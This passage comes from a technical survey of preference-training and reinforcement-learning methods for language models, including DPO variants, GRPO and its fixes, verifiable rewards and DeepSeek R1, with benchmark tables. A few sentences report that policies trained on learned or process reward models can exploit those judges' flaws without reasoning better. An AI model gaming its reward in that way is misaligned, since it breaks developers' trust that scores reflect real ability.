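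With such tests, a university group could make the case for a new loss cheaply. It could train a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback with one eight-processor machine, then report a score without hiring evaluators. The scores reflected GPT-4 Turbo's preferences among chat answers, and the correction adjusted only for length. In some of these experiments, an earlier version of GPT-4 had also labelled the training pairs.

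The SimPO results show that such a score can rise sharply without a similar gain in general ability. SimPO raised Llama 3 8B Instruct from 26.0% to 44.7%, ten points above the 70-billion-parameter model of the same family, but its score on GSM8K fell from 68.7% to 50.7% over the same training. SimPO's strongest model started from Google's Gemma 2 9B and reached 72.4%, compared with 55.0% for a version of GPT-4 Turbo. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote on anonymous answers, it moved from 36th place to 25th in September 2024. That was the best position of any model with fewer than 10 billion parameters, but the improvement was much smaller than the automatic score suggested.

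### How the losses compare

Meng and colleagues also ran the widest comparison of these methods. They used two base models, which they first fine-tuned on public conversations, and two instruction-tuned models. For the instruction-tuned models, they collected new pairs by sampling five responses to each prompt and using a small ranking model to pick the best and worst. The first four columns give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

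| Method | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 8B, instruct | GSM8K (Llama 3 8B, instruct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% | 68.7% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% | 49.8% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 20.3% | 14.4% | 35.6% | 58.2% |
| KTO | 13.1% | 24.5% | 14.2% | 33.1% | 57.0% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 24.5% | 12.2% | 28.5% | 64.6% |
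| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% | 50.7% |

SimPO has the highest win rate in every column, and DPO comes second among the methods shown. The order is almost reversed on mathematics. Meng and colleagues suggest that ORPO keeps its score there because of the supervised term in its loss. That term can counteract likelihood displacement, which matters most when the two answers differ by a single wrong digit.

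This comparison comes from the SimPO paper, which tuned every method, but not equally. Its published search ranges allow 48 combinations of settings for SimPO and 12 for DPO. It tried the same four learning rates for all methods, up to 0.000001. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 0.000005 for KTO, so KTO may never have had a suitable rate. The ORPO runs started from supervised models because that worked better than starting from base models. This made the comparison fairer, but it weakens ORPO's claim that a separate supervised stage is unnecessary.

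The KTO and SimPO papers report conflicting GSM8K results for ORPO, though both used Mistral-based models trained on UltraFeedback. In the KTO paper, ORPO scored 36.5%, below both the supervised model (39.0%) and KTO (53.5%). In the SimPO paper, ORPO scored 42.2%, above both the supervised model (28.1%) and KTO (38.5%). Even the supervised baselines differ by 11 points, so training settings and test format evidently matter about as much as the choice of loss.

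DPO's result is more trustworthy than SimPO's because the team that reported it had no stake in DPO. IPO, KTO and ORPO all scored below DPO on length-controlled win rate in all four settings, and Meng and colleagues observed that many DPO variants show no advantage over the original. SimPO's lead of about 4 to 6 points over DPO may well be real, but a neutral group would need to reproduce it with an equal hyperparameter search for each method.

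### Training without an anchor

The practical reason to remove the reference model is to save memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the saving at 70 to 140 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model, the size of its weights at one or two bytes per parameter. The saving can be small in practice. Meng and colleagues found that their method without a reference model used about 10% less memory per processor and 20% less running time than an ordinary implementation of DPO. Running DPO's reference model before training eliminates the memory advantage.

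The guide also argues that the reference model becomes less relevant as the policy moves away from it. But it warns that without one, a policy is freer to drift or collapse, and that SimPO can be less stable than DPO under aggressive training. It reports no experiment on either point. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) presents a theorem that, in the extreme case, a policy that maximises expected reward with no KL penalty gives all its probability to the single highest-scoring response. SimPO is not quite in this position, because it trains on fixed pairs and its updates shrink once a pair has cleared the margin.

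Meng and colleagues saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, and the policy's divergence from its starting point stayed fairly small. They credit small learning rates, varied training data and the general robustness of language models. However, these runs made only one pass through the data, which had worked best in preliminary tests of one to three passes, so they are weak evidence about long training. The researchers also warn that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model degenerates.

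Likelihood displacement is one way this could happen. If the preferred answer's log-probability per token in the earlier example dropped from −1.0 to −2.0 and the rejected answer's from −0.8 to −3.0, SimPO's loss would fall from 1.62 to 0.31. DPO has the same weakness, so a reference model is not a complete safeguard. ORPO's supervised term gives it some protection.

KTO provides a more direct test, since Ethayarajh and colleagues tried it with and without a reference model. Removing the reference model lowered the GSM8K score from 53.5% to 47.5% and made the results more sensitive to the weights on good and bad responses. This version still beat DPO on GSM8K, so the reference model helped but was not essential.

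Researchers kept using these losses in 2025. *MDPO* (2025) adapts SimPO to mathematical reasoning, and *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factually accurate. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses IPO in safety training, on the grounds that its bounded preferences cannot overwhelm the KL penalty. The Allen Institute's Tülu 3 had already combined SimPO's division by length with DPO's reference model in 2024.

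## The case for keeping reinforcement learning and dropping the value model

DPO and its successors avoided PPO's heavy computing demands by training on a fixed set of responses. In February 2024, researchers at the Canadian company Cohere and at DeepSeek argued that the policy should keep writing new responses during training, as in PPO. They thought most of the computing demands came from other parts of PPO, above all the value model. Both groups replaced the value model with a simple calculation that compares each response's reward with those of the policy's other responses to the same prompt.

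### A response as a single action

Training in standard reinforcement learning problems often starts from a random policy, and the updates can be large and noisy. PPO's value model reduces the noise but adds some systematic error, and PPO's clipping limits the size of the changes. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argued that these measures are rarely necessary for a language model. After pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the model gives most of the probability at each step to a few tokens, so updates vary much less than one would expect from the size of the vocabulary.

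*Back to Basics* tested which parts of PPO were necessary by varying or removing them, using Llama 7B and Anthropic's dialogues. One setting, λ, controls how much PPO relies on the value model's predictions instead of the reward the finished response earned. The less PPO relied on the predictions, the higher its reward. Removing PPO's clipping did no harm either, since it had affected less than 5% of the loss on average.

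The Cohere team also saw little reason for PPO to treat each token as a separate action when the reward model scores only complete responses. If the whole response is one action, a much older algorithm applies: REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. For a response y to a prompt x, it changes the model's parameters in the direction

(R(x, y) − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here R is the reward minus the KL penalty, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that makes y more likely. Training makes a response more likely if R is above the baseline b and less likely if R is below it.

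Any baseline b that doesn't depend on the response y leaves the average update unchanged. The probabilities of all responses must add up to 1, so pushing every response equally hard cancels out on average. But a good baseline reduces noise. If all rewards lie between 9 and 10 and b is zero, every sampled response gets a strong push upwards, even if it is worse than usual.

A simple baseline is the running average of all rewards so far. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Wouter Kool and colleagues proposed in 2019, samples k responses to each prompt and uses the average reward of the other k − 1 responses as each response's baseline. Suppose four responses earn 2, 1, 1 and 0. The first has a baseline of (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67, so its advantage is +1.33. The last has a baseline of 1.33 and an advantage of −1.33, and the middle two have advantages of zero. Leaving out a response's own reward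 keeps the baseline independent of that response.

The table gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 judged each method's output better than the reference summary or the preferred response in the original data. RAFT and RLOO both sampled four responses per prompt, and RAFT fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring one.

| Method | Reddit summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
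|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RAFT, four responses | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| REINFORCE, running average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

Even REINFORCE with a running average beat PPO in all three settings. But PPO's responses in the Llama dialogues averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with about 61 for RLOO and 104 for DPO, so that run had probably gone wrong. RLOO's 32-point lead there is therefore weak evidence of how it would do against a well-tuned PPO.

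The results against DPO are closer. DPO beat REINFORCE with a running average on both dialogue tests, and only the methods that sampled several responses per prompt, which takes time, did better than DPO throughout. Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare GPT-4's judgements with human ones or study overoptimisation. They found that noise in the rewards harmed RLOO less than RAFT, which suffers more when noise ranks the wrong response highest.

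### GRPO, step by step

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes training a model to solve mathematical problems and raises two objections to the value model. The value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train when the reward arrives only at the end. For a solution several hundred tokens long, it must learn from a single score how promising the solution looked after every token.

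Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) works as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of G responses to one question.
2. A reward model scores them, giving r₁ to r_G.
3. Each response's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation: A_i = (r_i − mean) / std.
4. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage.
5. The policy is updated with PPO's clipped objective, minus a KL term.

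With |y_i| for the number of tokens in response i, and ρ for PPO's ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, the objective is

maximise (1/G) × Σ_i (1/|y_i|) × Σ_t [min(ρ_i,t × A_i, clip(ρ_i,t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i) − β × KL_i,t]

InstructGPT subtracted the KL charge from the reward. GRPO subtracts it from the objective instead, so the advantages depend only on the scores. For each token it uses the estimate

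KL = q − log q − 1, where q = π_ref / π.

The estimate is zero if the token's probability hasn't changed, 0.19 if it has doubled and 0.31 if it has halved. Unlike InstructGPT's penalty for a single token, it is never negative.

Suppose the group has eight responses, and a correct response scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If two are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If seven are correct, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.3307. Each correct response then gets only +0.38, while the wrong one gets −2.65. The rarer outcome always gets the larger advantage in absolute value, whether it is a correct answer to a hard question or a mistake on an easy one. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every score equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero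 and the policy learns nothing from the question.

The larger the value model, the more memory dropping it saves. When it is as large as the policy, dropping it halves the number of parameters being trained, which take more memory than frozen ones because each also needs a gradient and optimiser state. Dropping it would have saved little in the largest InstructGPT, whose value model was small. Without a value model, GRPO needs enough responses to each question for their average reward to be a useful baseline.

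### What DeepSeekMath tested

Shao and colleagues started from DeepSeekMath-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on worked solutions. They trained it with GRPO on about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and the MATH set of competition problems, sampling 64 responses to each question. The model's score rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, where GPT-4 scored 52.9%. Its scores on two Chinese tests outside the reinforcement learning data also rose, from 73.2% to 79.6% and from 84.6% to 88.8%.

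The reward still came from a learned model, although DeepSeek had based that model's training labels on whether answers were correct. In effect, the model estimated something a program could have checked directly.

The clipping in GRPO had no effect in this run because the policy was updated only once after each round of sampling. The new and old probabilities were therefore identical when the update was computed, and every ratio was 1. Apart from its scaling and KL term, GRPO was close to REINFORCE here, with the group's average reward as the baseline.

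Smaller experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter model support the case for online training. In one pair of runs, the researchers fine-tuned the model only on responses with correct answers. Sampling those responses from the current model worked about as well at first as sampling them from the starting model, then clearly better as the two models diverged. GRPO, which also learns from wrong answers, did better still, and it improved further when a reward model scored each step of the solution. None of these comparisons included PPO, so they don't show how a value model would have affected the results.

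The 7B experiment also raised doubts about what reinforcement learning had taught the model. When the researchers sampled several answers to each question and took the most common one, the trained model was right more often than before. But the chance that at least one answer was correct did not improve. They concluded that training seemed to make correct answers more consistent without adding fundamental ability, and suspected this was partly because they had reused questions from supervised fine-tuning. Bai and colleagues had speculated similarly about RLHF in 2022.

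### Two divisions that distort the update

DeepSeek used GRPO again for R1. After R1's release in January 2025, many other groups adopted the algorithm and examined its formula. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) objected to both divisions in the formula.

The first is the division by response length. Suppose two wrong answers have the same advantage, −0.58, but one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. Each token gets a weight of −0.0058 in the short answer and −0.00058 in the long one. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and it favours short answers among the correct ones.

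The second is the division by the standard deviation. If four of eight answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles the advantages. If seven are correct, it triples them. Questions that the policy nearly always gets right or wrong therefore get more weight than moderately difficult ones, and the effect grows with group size. With one correct answer in 64, the division multiplies the advantages by about eight.

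The team's fix, called Dr. GRPO (for "done right"), removes both divisions. The resulting advantages match those of RLOO, the leave-one-out method that Cohere had tested on human preferences, except for a constant factor. In the group with two correct answers, the advantages become +0.75 and −0.25, and multiplying them by 8/7 gives RLOO's +0.86 and −0.29. This factor changes only the size of each step, so adjusting the learning rate can compensate for it.

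Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using a program to check the answers. Responses got longer under both methods as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept getting longer after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited their length and made wrong answers to the test questions much shorter. Accuracy stayed about the same. Many researchers had taken the growing length of R1-Zero's responses as a sign that it was learning to reason, but this result suggests that GRPO's formula may have caused part of the growth.

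The length problem predates GRPO. All five open-source PPO implementations the team examined divided by response length, although the PPO objective in the team's paper does not. The team suspected that programmers had carried the habit over from pretraining, where dividing by length is harmless because every block of text has the same length.

### Wasted groups and tight limits

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, began with an attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's results. Plain GRPO brought the base model Qwen2.5-32B to only 30% on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, while DeepSeek had reported 47% for the same base model. The team then added five changes one after another, averaging the score over 32 attempts at each problem.

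| Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| Penalise responses gradually as they near the length limit | 41% |
| Give every token in the group equal weight | 42% |
| Discard groups that are all right or all wrong | 50% |

The first and third changes deal with responses that are cut off at the length limit. Plain GRPO scored these as failures, even when the reasoning was sound. In the final version, the length penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily over the next 4,096.

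Raising the upper clipping limit addresses a loss of variety in the responses. With ε at 0.2, the objective stops rewarding increases in a token's probability from 0.01 once it passes 0.012 in one round. For a token at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. Likely tokens can therefore become near-certain, while unlikely ones that might start a better solution barely increase. In the team's early runs, the responses in some groups became almost identical. The team raised the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and left the lower one unchanged, because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero.

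Weighting every token equally is another way to address the length problem that Liu and colleagues described. It added only one point, but the team reports that it made training more stable.

The largest gain came from discarding groups whose answers all received the same score. As the policy improves, it gets more questions right on every attempt, so fewer groups in a batch contribute to the update. DAPO keeps sampling until the batch contains only groups with both right and wrong answers. The eight-point gain from this step may depend on the earlier changes, because the team did not report each change on its own. DAPO also needed half as many training steps as DeepSeek's run, but the steps do not use equal amounts of compute, since DAPO samples extra groups and discards them.

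DAPO has no KL penalty. Its developers reasoned that a model learning to write long solutions has to move far from its starting point anyway. Liu and colleagues argued that the penalty keeps the policy near text on which a learned reward model is reliable, which isn't necessary when a program checks the answers. Without the penalty, training doesn't need a reference model. With the value model also gone and a program in place of the reward model, only the policy remains of PPO's four models.

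### One ratio for the whole response

Cohere had found clipping unnecessary when the policy changed little between sampling and updating. But large reasoning runs often make many updates per round of sampling to save computing time. DAPO made 16, so its probability ratios could move well away from 1, and the method of calculating them began to matter in practice.

The ratios are importance weights, which correct for the fact that an older policy wrote the responses. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, pointed out that such a correction works on average over many samples, but GRPO has only one sample for each token position. They argued that its token ratios therefore mostly add noise, which builds up over long responses and can make training collapse. Since the reward applies to the whole response, they proposed that the ratio should too:

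s = (π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x))^(1/|y|)

The ratio s is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If one token's probability doubles and another's halves, GRPO has ratios of 2 and 0.5, while s stays at 1. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) clips s at tight limits, 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above. If one token in a correct 1,000-token response doubles in probability and nothing offsets it, s rises to 1.0007 and the whole response drops out of the update. GSPO clipped roughly a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, yet the model trained with it learned more from the same amount of computing.

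The Alibaba team had a particular reason to avoid token ratios. Many of its models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, about 10% of the experts used for a given response changed after each update, so the probabilities of individual tokens changed sharply. GRPO trained properly only when the researchers stored and reused the old choice of experts, which took extra memory and communication. GSPO worked without this, and Alibaba used it for its latest Qwen3 models.

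Later work questions the explanation for GSPO's results more than the results themselves. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a model of the same type with GSPO's clipping, once with the sequence ratio as a weight and once without. The learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that the benefit comes from clipping whole responses. The paper calls this evidence preliminary.

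*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) objects that a single ratio hides which tokens deserve credit, and that tight limits can slow learning. The first objection is weaker than it seems, because GRPO also gives every token in a response the same advantage. Its ratios measure how far a token's probability has moved, not whether the token helped. *HISPO* (2026) similarly objects to treating a long chain of reasoning as one unit, and proposes dividing it into segments. Both papers aim to recover some of the detail within a response that a value model was meant to provide.

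### What open recipes use

Published recipes combine these repairs in different ways. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) trained a range of open base models, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) started with mathematics before moving to other kinds of reasoning, and *AgentMath* (2025) trained models to use tools for mathematics.

| Recipe | Divides by standard deviation | Averages token losses over | KL penalty | Upper clipping limit |
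|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, February 2024 | Yes | Each response | Yes | Same as lower |
| Liu and colleagues, March 2025 | No | A fixed length | No | Same as lower |
| *DAPO*, March 2025 | Yes | The whole group | No | Higher |
| *SimpleRL-Zoo*, March 2025 | Yes | The whole group | Yes | Same as lower |
| *Reasoning Curriculum*, October 2025 | Yes | The whole group | No | Set separately |
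| *AgentMath*, December 2025 | Yes | Each response | No | Higher |

None of these recipes uses a value model. The two from late 2025 also omit the KL penalty to encourage exploration, and they follow DAPO in separating the clipping limits or raising the upper one. But they still divide by the standard deviation, and *AgentMath* also divides by response length, although Liu and colleagues had identified both divisions as sources of bias months earlier.

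## The case for checking answers instead of judging them

Developers began training reward models because nobody could write a formula for a good summary or a helpful reply. For some tasks, though, a program can score the response by comparing a mathematics answer with the known answer or by running code on test cases. Supporters of verifiable rewards argue that developers need neither human preferences nor a model of them for such tasks. Once a question has a reference answer, scoring another response takes almost no work. The check also applies the same standard throughout training, while a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's responses drift away from the text the reward model was trained on.

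This argument applies only to tasks whose answers a program can check. Even on those tasks, checking only the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound derivation, and researchers disagreed for several years about how much that matters.

### STaR: learning from reasoning that led to the right answer

An early version of the idea dates from March 2022, the same month as the InstructGPT paper. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, set out to train a model to write out its reasoning before it answered. Datasets of questions and answers were plentiful, but worked-out reasoning was expensive to collect. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, has the model produce its own:

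1. The model reads a few questions with worked-out reasoning, then a new question, and writes its own reasoning and answer.
2. A program keeps the reasoning if the answer is right.
3. If the answer is wrong, the model tries again with the right answer in its prompt as a hint. A program keeps the new reasoning if it ends in that answer, and removes the hint from the training example.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on everything kept, then repeat the process with the improved model until accuracy stops rising.

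Without the hints, the model would learn nothing from questions it can't yet solve, and progress would stop. Zelikman and colleagues showed that the rest of the loop approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The update direction is

E[1(answer is correct) × ∇ log π(reasoning, answer | question)],

where 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is REINFORCE without a baseline. A wrong answer contributes nothing to the update, whereas GRPO would give it a negative advantage and make it less likely.

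The researchers tested STaR on GPT-J, which Rafailov and colleagues later used for DPO. GPT-J trained with STaR scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. It scored about 60% when fine-tuned to give answers directly, and a fine-tuned model 30 times larger scored 73.0%. On sums of numbers with up to five digits, GPT-J scored 89.5% after 16 rounds of STaR, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without any reasoning. Before training, GPT-J got less than 1% of two-digit sums right.

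The method assumes that reasoning that ends in a right answer is better than reasoning that doesn't. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a model that guesses at random is right a fifth of the time, and the bad reasoning behind those correct guesses enters the training data. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that repeated training on correct answers also often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

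### Rewarding the answer or each step

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared outcome-based feedback, which scores only the final answer, with process-based feedback, which scores each step of the reasoning. Outcome feedback was enough to get final answers right, and it needed fewer labels. Getting the reasoning right as well required process feedback or something that approximated it. They recommended outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere, such as in education, where the steps themselves matter.

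Process feedback usually comes from a process reward model (PRM), which is trained on labelled solutions to judge individual steps. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes the usual labelling rule. An annotator looks for the first significant error, meaning a step that is wrong or that makes the right answer unreachable unless the solver revises it. Steps before the error count as correct and later ones as incorrect.

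*Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) scores a whole solution in a common way, by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. If a solution has ten steps and the PRM gives each a 95% chance of being correct, the score is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If one of those steps has only a 10% chance, the score falls to about 0.06. A solution that reaches the right answer through two errors that cancel out would therefore score badly, although an answer checker would give it full marks.

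In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI produced the best-known evidence for step labels. They collected about 800,000 step labels in a dataset called PRM800K and used the resulting PRM to pick the best of many solutions to each problem in a sample from MATH. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers. But the experiment used the PRM to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. During training, a policy has many chances to find responses that a reward model overrates.

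Step labels are also expensive. *MM-PRM* (2025) notes that PRM800K needed human experts and describes a cheaper method, Monte Carlo estimation. A model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the share of continuations that reach the right answer becomes the step's label. If six of eight do, the step scores 0.75. This requires no annotators, but the labels again come from checking final answers. A capable model may also recover from a mistaken step, which then scores too high.

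Even with good labels, a PRM is still a learned judge. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that PRMs bring back the vulnerability to gaming that verifiable rewards had removed for final answers. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy trained directly on a PRM's scores can exploit the PRM's flaws without reasoning any better. PRM research is also still concentrated on formal reasoning, where logic can settle whether a step is correct, according to *PRO-Step* (2026).

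### o1 and Tülu 3

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 as a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking about each question. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, o1 solved 74% of problems on a single attempt, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, solved 12%. OpenAI did not publish the training algorithm, reward or data, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. The announcement was evidence that reinforcement learning could greatly improve reasoning, but other groups couldn't tell whether OpenAI had rewarded reasoning steps, final answers or both.

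Two months later, the Allen Institute for AI published a complete recipe in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a response earns a reward only if a program confirms that it is correct. The prompts came from GSM8K, MATH and a set of instructions with checkable constraints.

RLVR was the last and smallest part of the training, after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Some of the preference pairs for DPO included responses from the fine-tuned model. In his book, Lambert puts the scale at about a million preference pairs for DPO and about 10,000 prompts for RLVR. The scores below are for the 405-billion-parameter model after each stage.

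| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 95.7 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| Average over ten tests | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

In this recipe, verifiable rewards supplemented preference training rather than replacing it. DPO accounts for nearly all of the improvement in chat but lowered the MATH score. RLVR then raised it above its pre-DPO level, although some of RLVR's training prompts came from MATH. No other score in the table rose by as much as two points after RLVR, and the coding score fell slightly.

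### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning from a base model

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) made a stronger claim, that human-written solutions can hold a model back. It argued that these solutions often leave out the checking and reconsidering that went into them, and that a model trained to imitate people is limited to human methods. DeepSeek therefore trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no supervised fine-tuning. The base model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token.

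The prompt told the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another, but not how to reason. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts:

reward = accuracy reward + format reward

For a mathematics problem, the accuracy reward was 1 if the answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, it came from running the code on test cases. The format reward depended on whether the response used the tags correctly. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so once every response in a group uses the tags correctly, the format reward cancels out and only accuracy affects the update.

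DeepSeek's reasoning data for R1 consisted of about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, along with some bug-fixing tasks. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 responses per question, for a total of about 5.3 million responses over 10,400 steps. That is roughly twenty times as many as InstructGPT's policy generated. DeepSeek kept a small KL penalty (β = 0.001) but replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore discouraged sudden changes without keeping the policy close to its starting point.

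DeepSeek also compared GRPO with PPO, which its 2024 paper on GRPO had not done. On MATH, with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did much worse than GRPO at the default λ of 0.95 but nearly matched it at λ = 1, where PPO relies least on the value model's predictions. This agrees with what Cohere's researchers had found on human preferences. DeepSeek suggested that long reasoning makes the value model's task harder because the policy may later reject what it wrote at the beginning.

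R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rises from 15.6% to 71.0% in the January 2025 preprint, but to 77.9% in the revised preprint and the version published in *Nature* in September 2025. In the revised text, accuracy jumps after the researchers double the maximum response length at step 8,200, which may explain the higher figure. Taking the most common of several answers raises accuracy to 86.7% in both versions.

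Responses got much longer during training, and the model rechecked its work more often. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. In one response, the model stopped partway through an equation, called this an "aha moment" and started again. DeepSeek had not trained it on examples of this behaviour after pretraining. On the hardest problems in MATH, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

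The reward may not explain all of this. Liu and colleagues later showed that GRPO's division by response length can make wrong answers longer. Raising the length limit also left more room for long responses. And V3-Base's training data already contained a great deal of mathematical reasoning, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledged that this data helped the base model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the best. It is therefore unclear whether RLVR creates new ability or makes existing ability more reliable.

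To check whether its results depended on reasoning copied from o1, DeepSeek ran the same kind of training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released a month before o1 was announced. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. The base model can't have learned from o1's output, so this is good evidence that the improvement doesn't require such output. However, the improvement was far smaller than R1-Zero's.

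### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was a poor assistant. It mixed English and Chinese within a single response, and its reasoning was hard to read. It scored 46.6% on IFEval and 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2, while DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model built on the same base, scored 86.1% and 70.0%. Neither the answer checker nor the format reward scored readability or writing quality.

DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four stages:

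1. The researchers fine-tuned V3-Base on a "cold-start" set of long, readable solutions.
2. They ran GRPO on reasoning problems with the rule-based rewards. They added a reward for the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language.
3. They sampled new solutions from this model, kept the correct and readable ones, added other kinds of examples, and fine-tuned V3-Base again on the result.
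4. They ran a final round of reinforcement learning, with rules for reasoning problems and reward models for general requests.

Lambert's book puts the cold-start set at more than 100,000 samples, but DeepSeek describes it as "thousands" in both versions of its paper and has published no exact count. To make the set, DeepSeek had R1-Zero generate several solutions to each problem and filtered out the wrong or unreadable ones. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote the rest based on their examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek said it chose this style mainly for product reasons, because users preferred reasoning in the first person. It cautioned that the style might also lead users to trust the model more than they should.

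In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the language reward kept the reasoning in one language without affecting mathematics scores, but it slightly lowered coding scores.

The fine-tuning set in the third stage contained 804,745 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning problems, mostly mathematics and code. The other 200,000 or so covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, and reused part of DeepSeek-V3's training data. A simple rule couldn't check the answers to some reasoning problems, so DeepSeek-V3 judged them against reference answers.

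The next table, from the revised version, shows how the model's scores changed. The Codeforces column gives a rating on the scale of a programming competition website.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1444 | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| R1 after cold-start fine-tuning | 59.0% | 1534 | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| R1 after reasoning reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 1687 | 72.0% | 55.8% |
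| R1 after fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 1746 | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| Final R1 | 79.8% | 2029 | 83.3% | 87.6% |

The first two rows partly support DeepSeek's view that human-style reasoning can hold a model back. After cold-start fine-tuning, R1 scored much lower on AIME than R1-Zero, which DeepSeek attributed to the small dataset. Even the final R1 did worse than R1-Zero on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%) and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). But the final R1 was far better at programming, so the later stages improved more than readability.

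R1 did about as well as the December 2024 version of o1 on mathematics, scoring 79.8% on AIME 2024 to o1's 79.2%. DeepSeek took o1's figures from OpenAI's reports because it had difficulty using the model from mainland China. It also tested R1 on the 2025 competition, held after R1 was trained, in case the earlier problems had been in the training data. R1 solved 75% of the 2025 problems and o1 solved 80%.

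### Four hundred steps of preference reward

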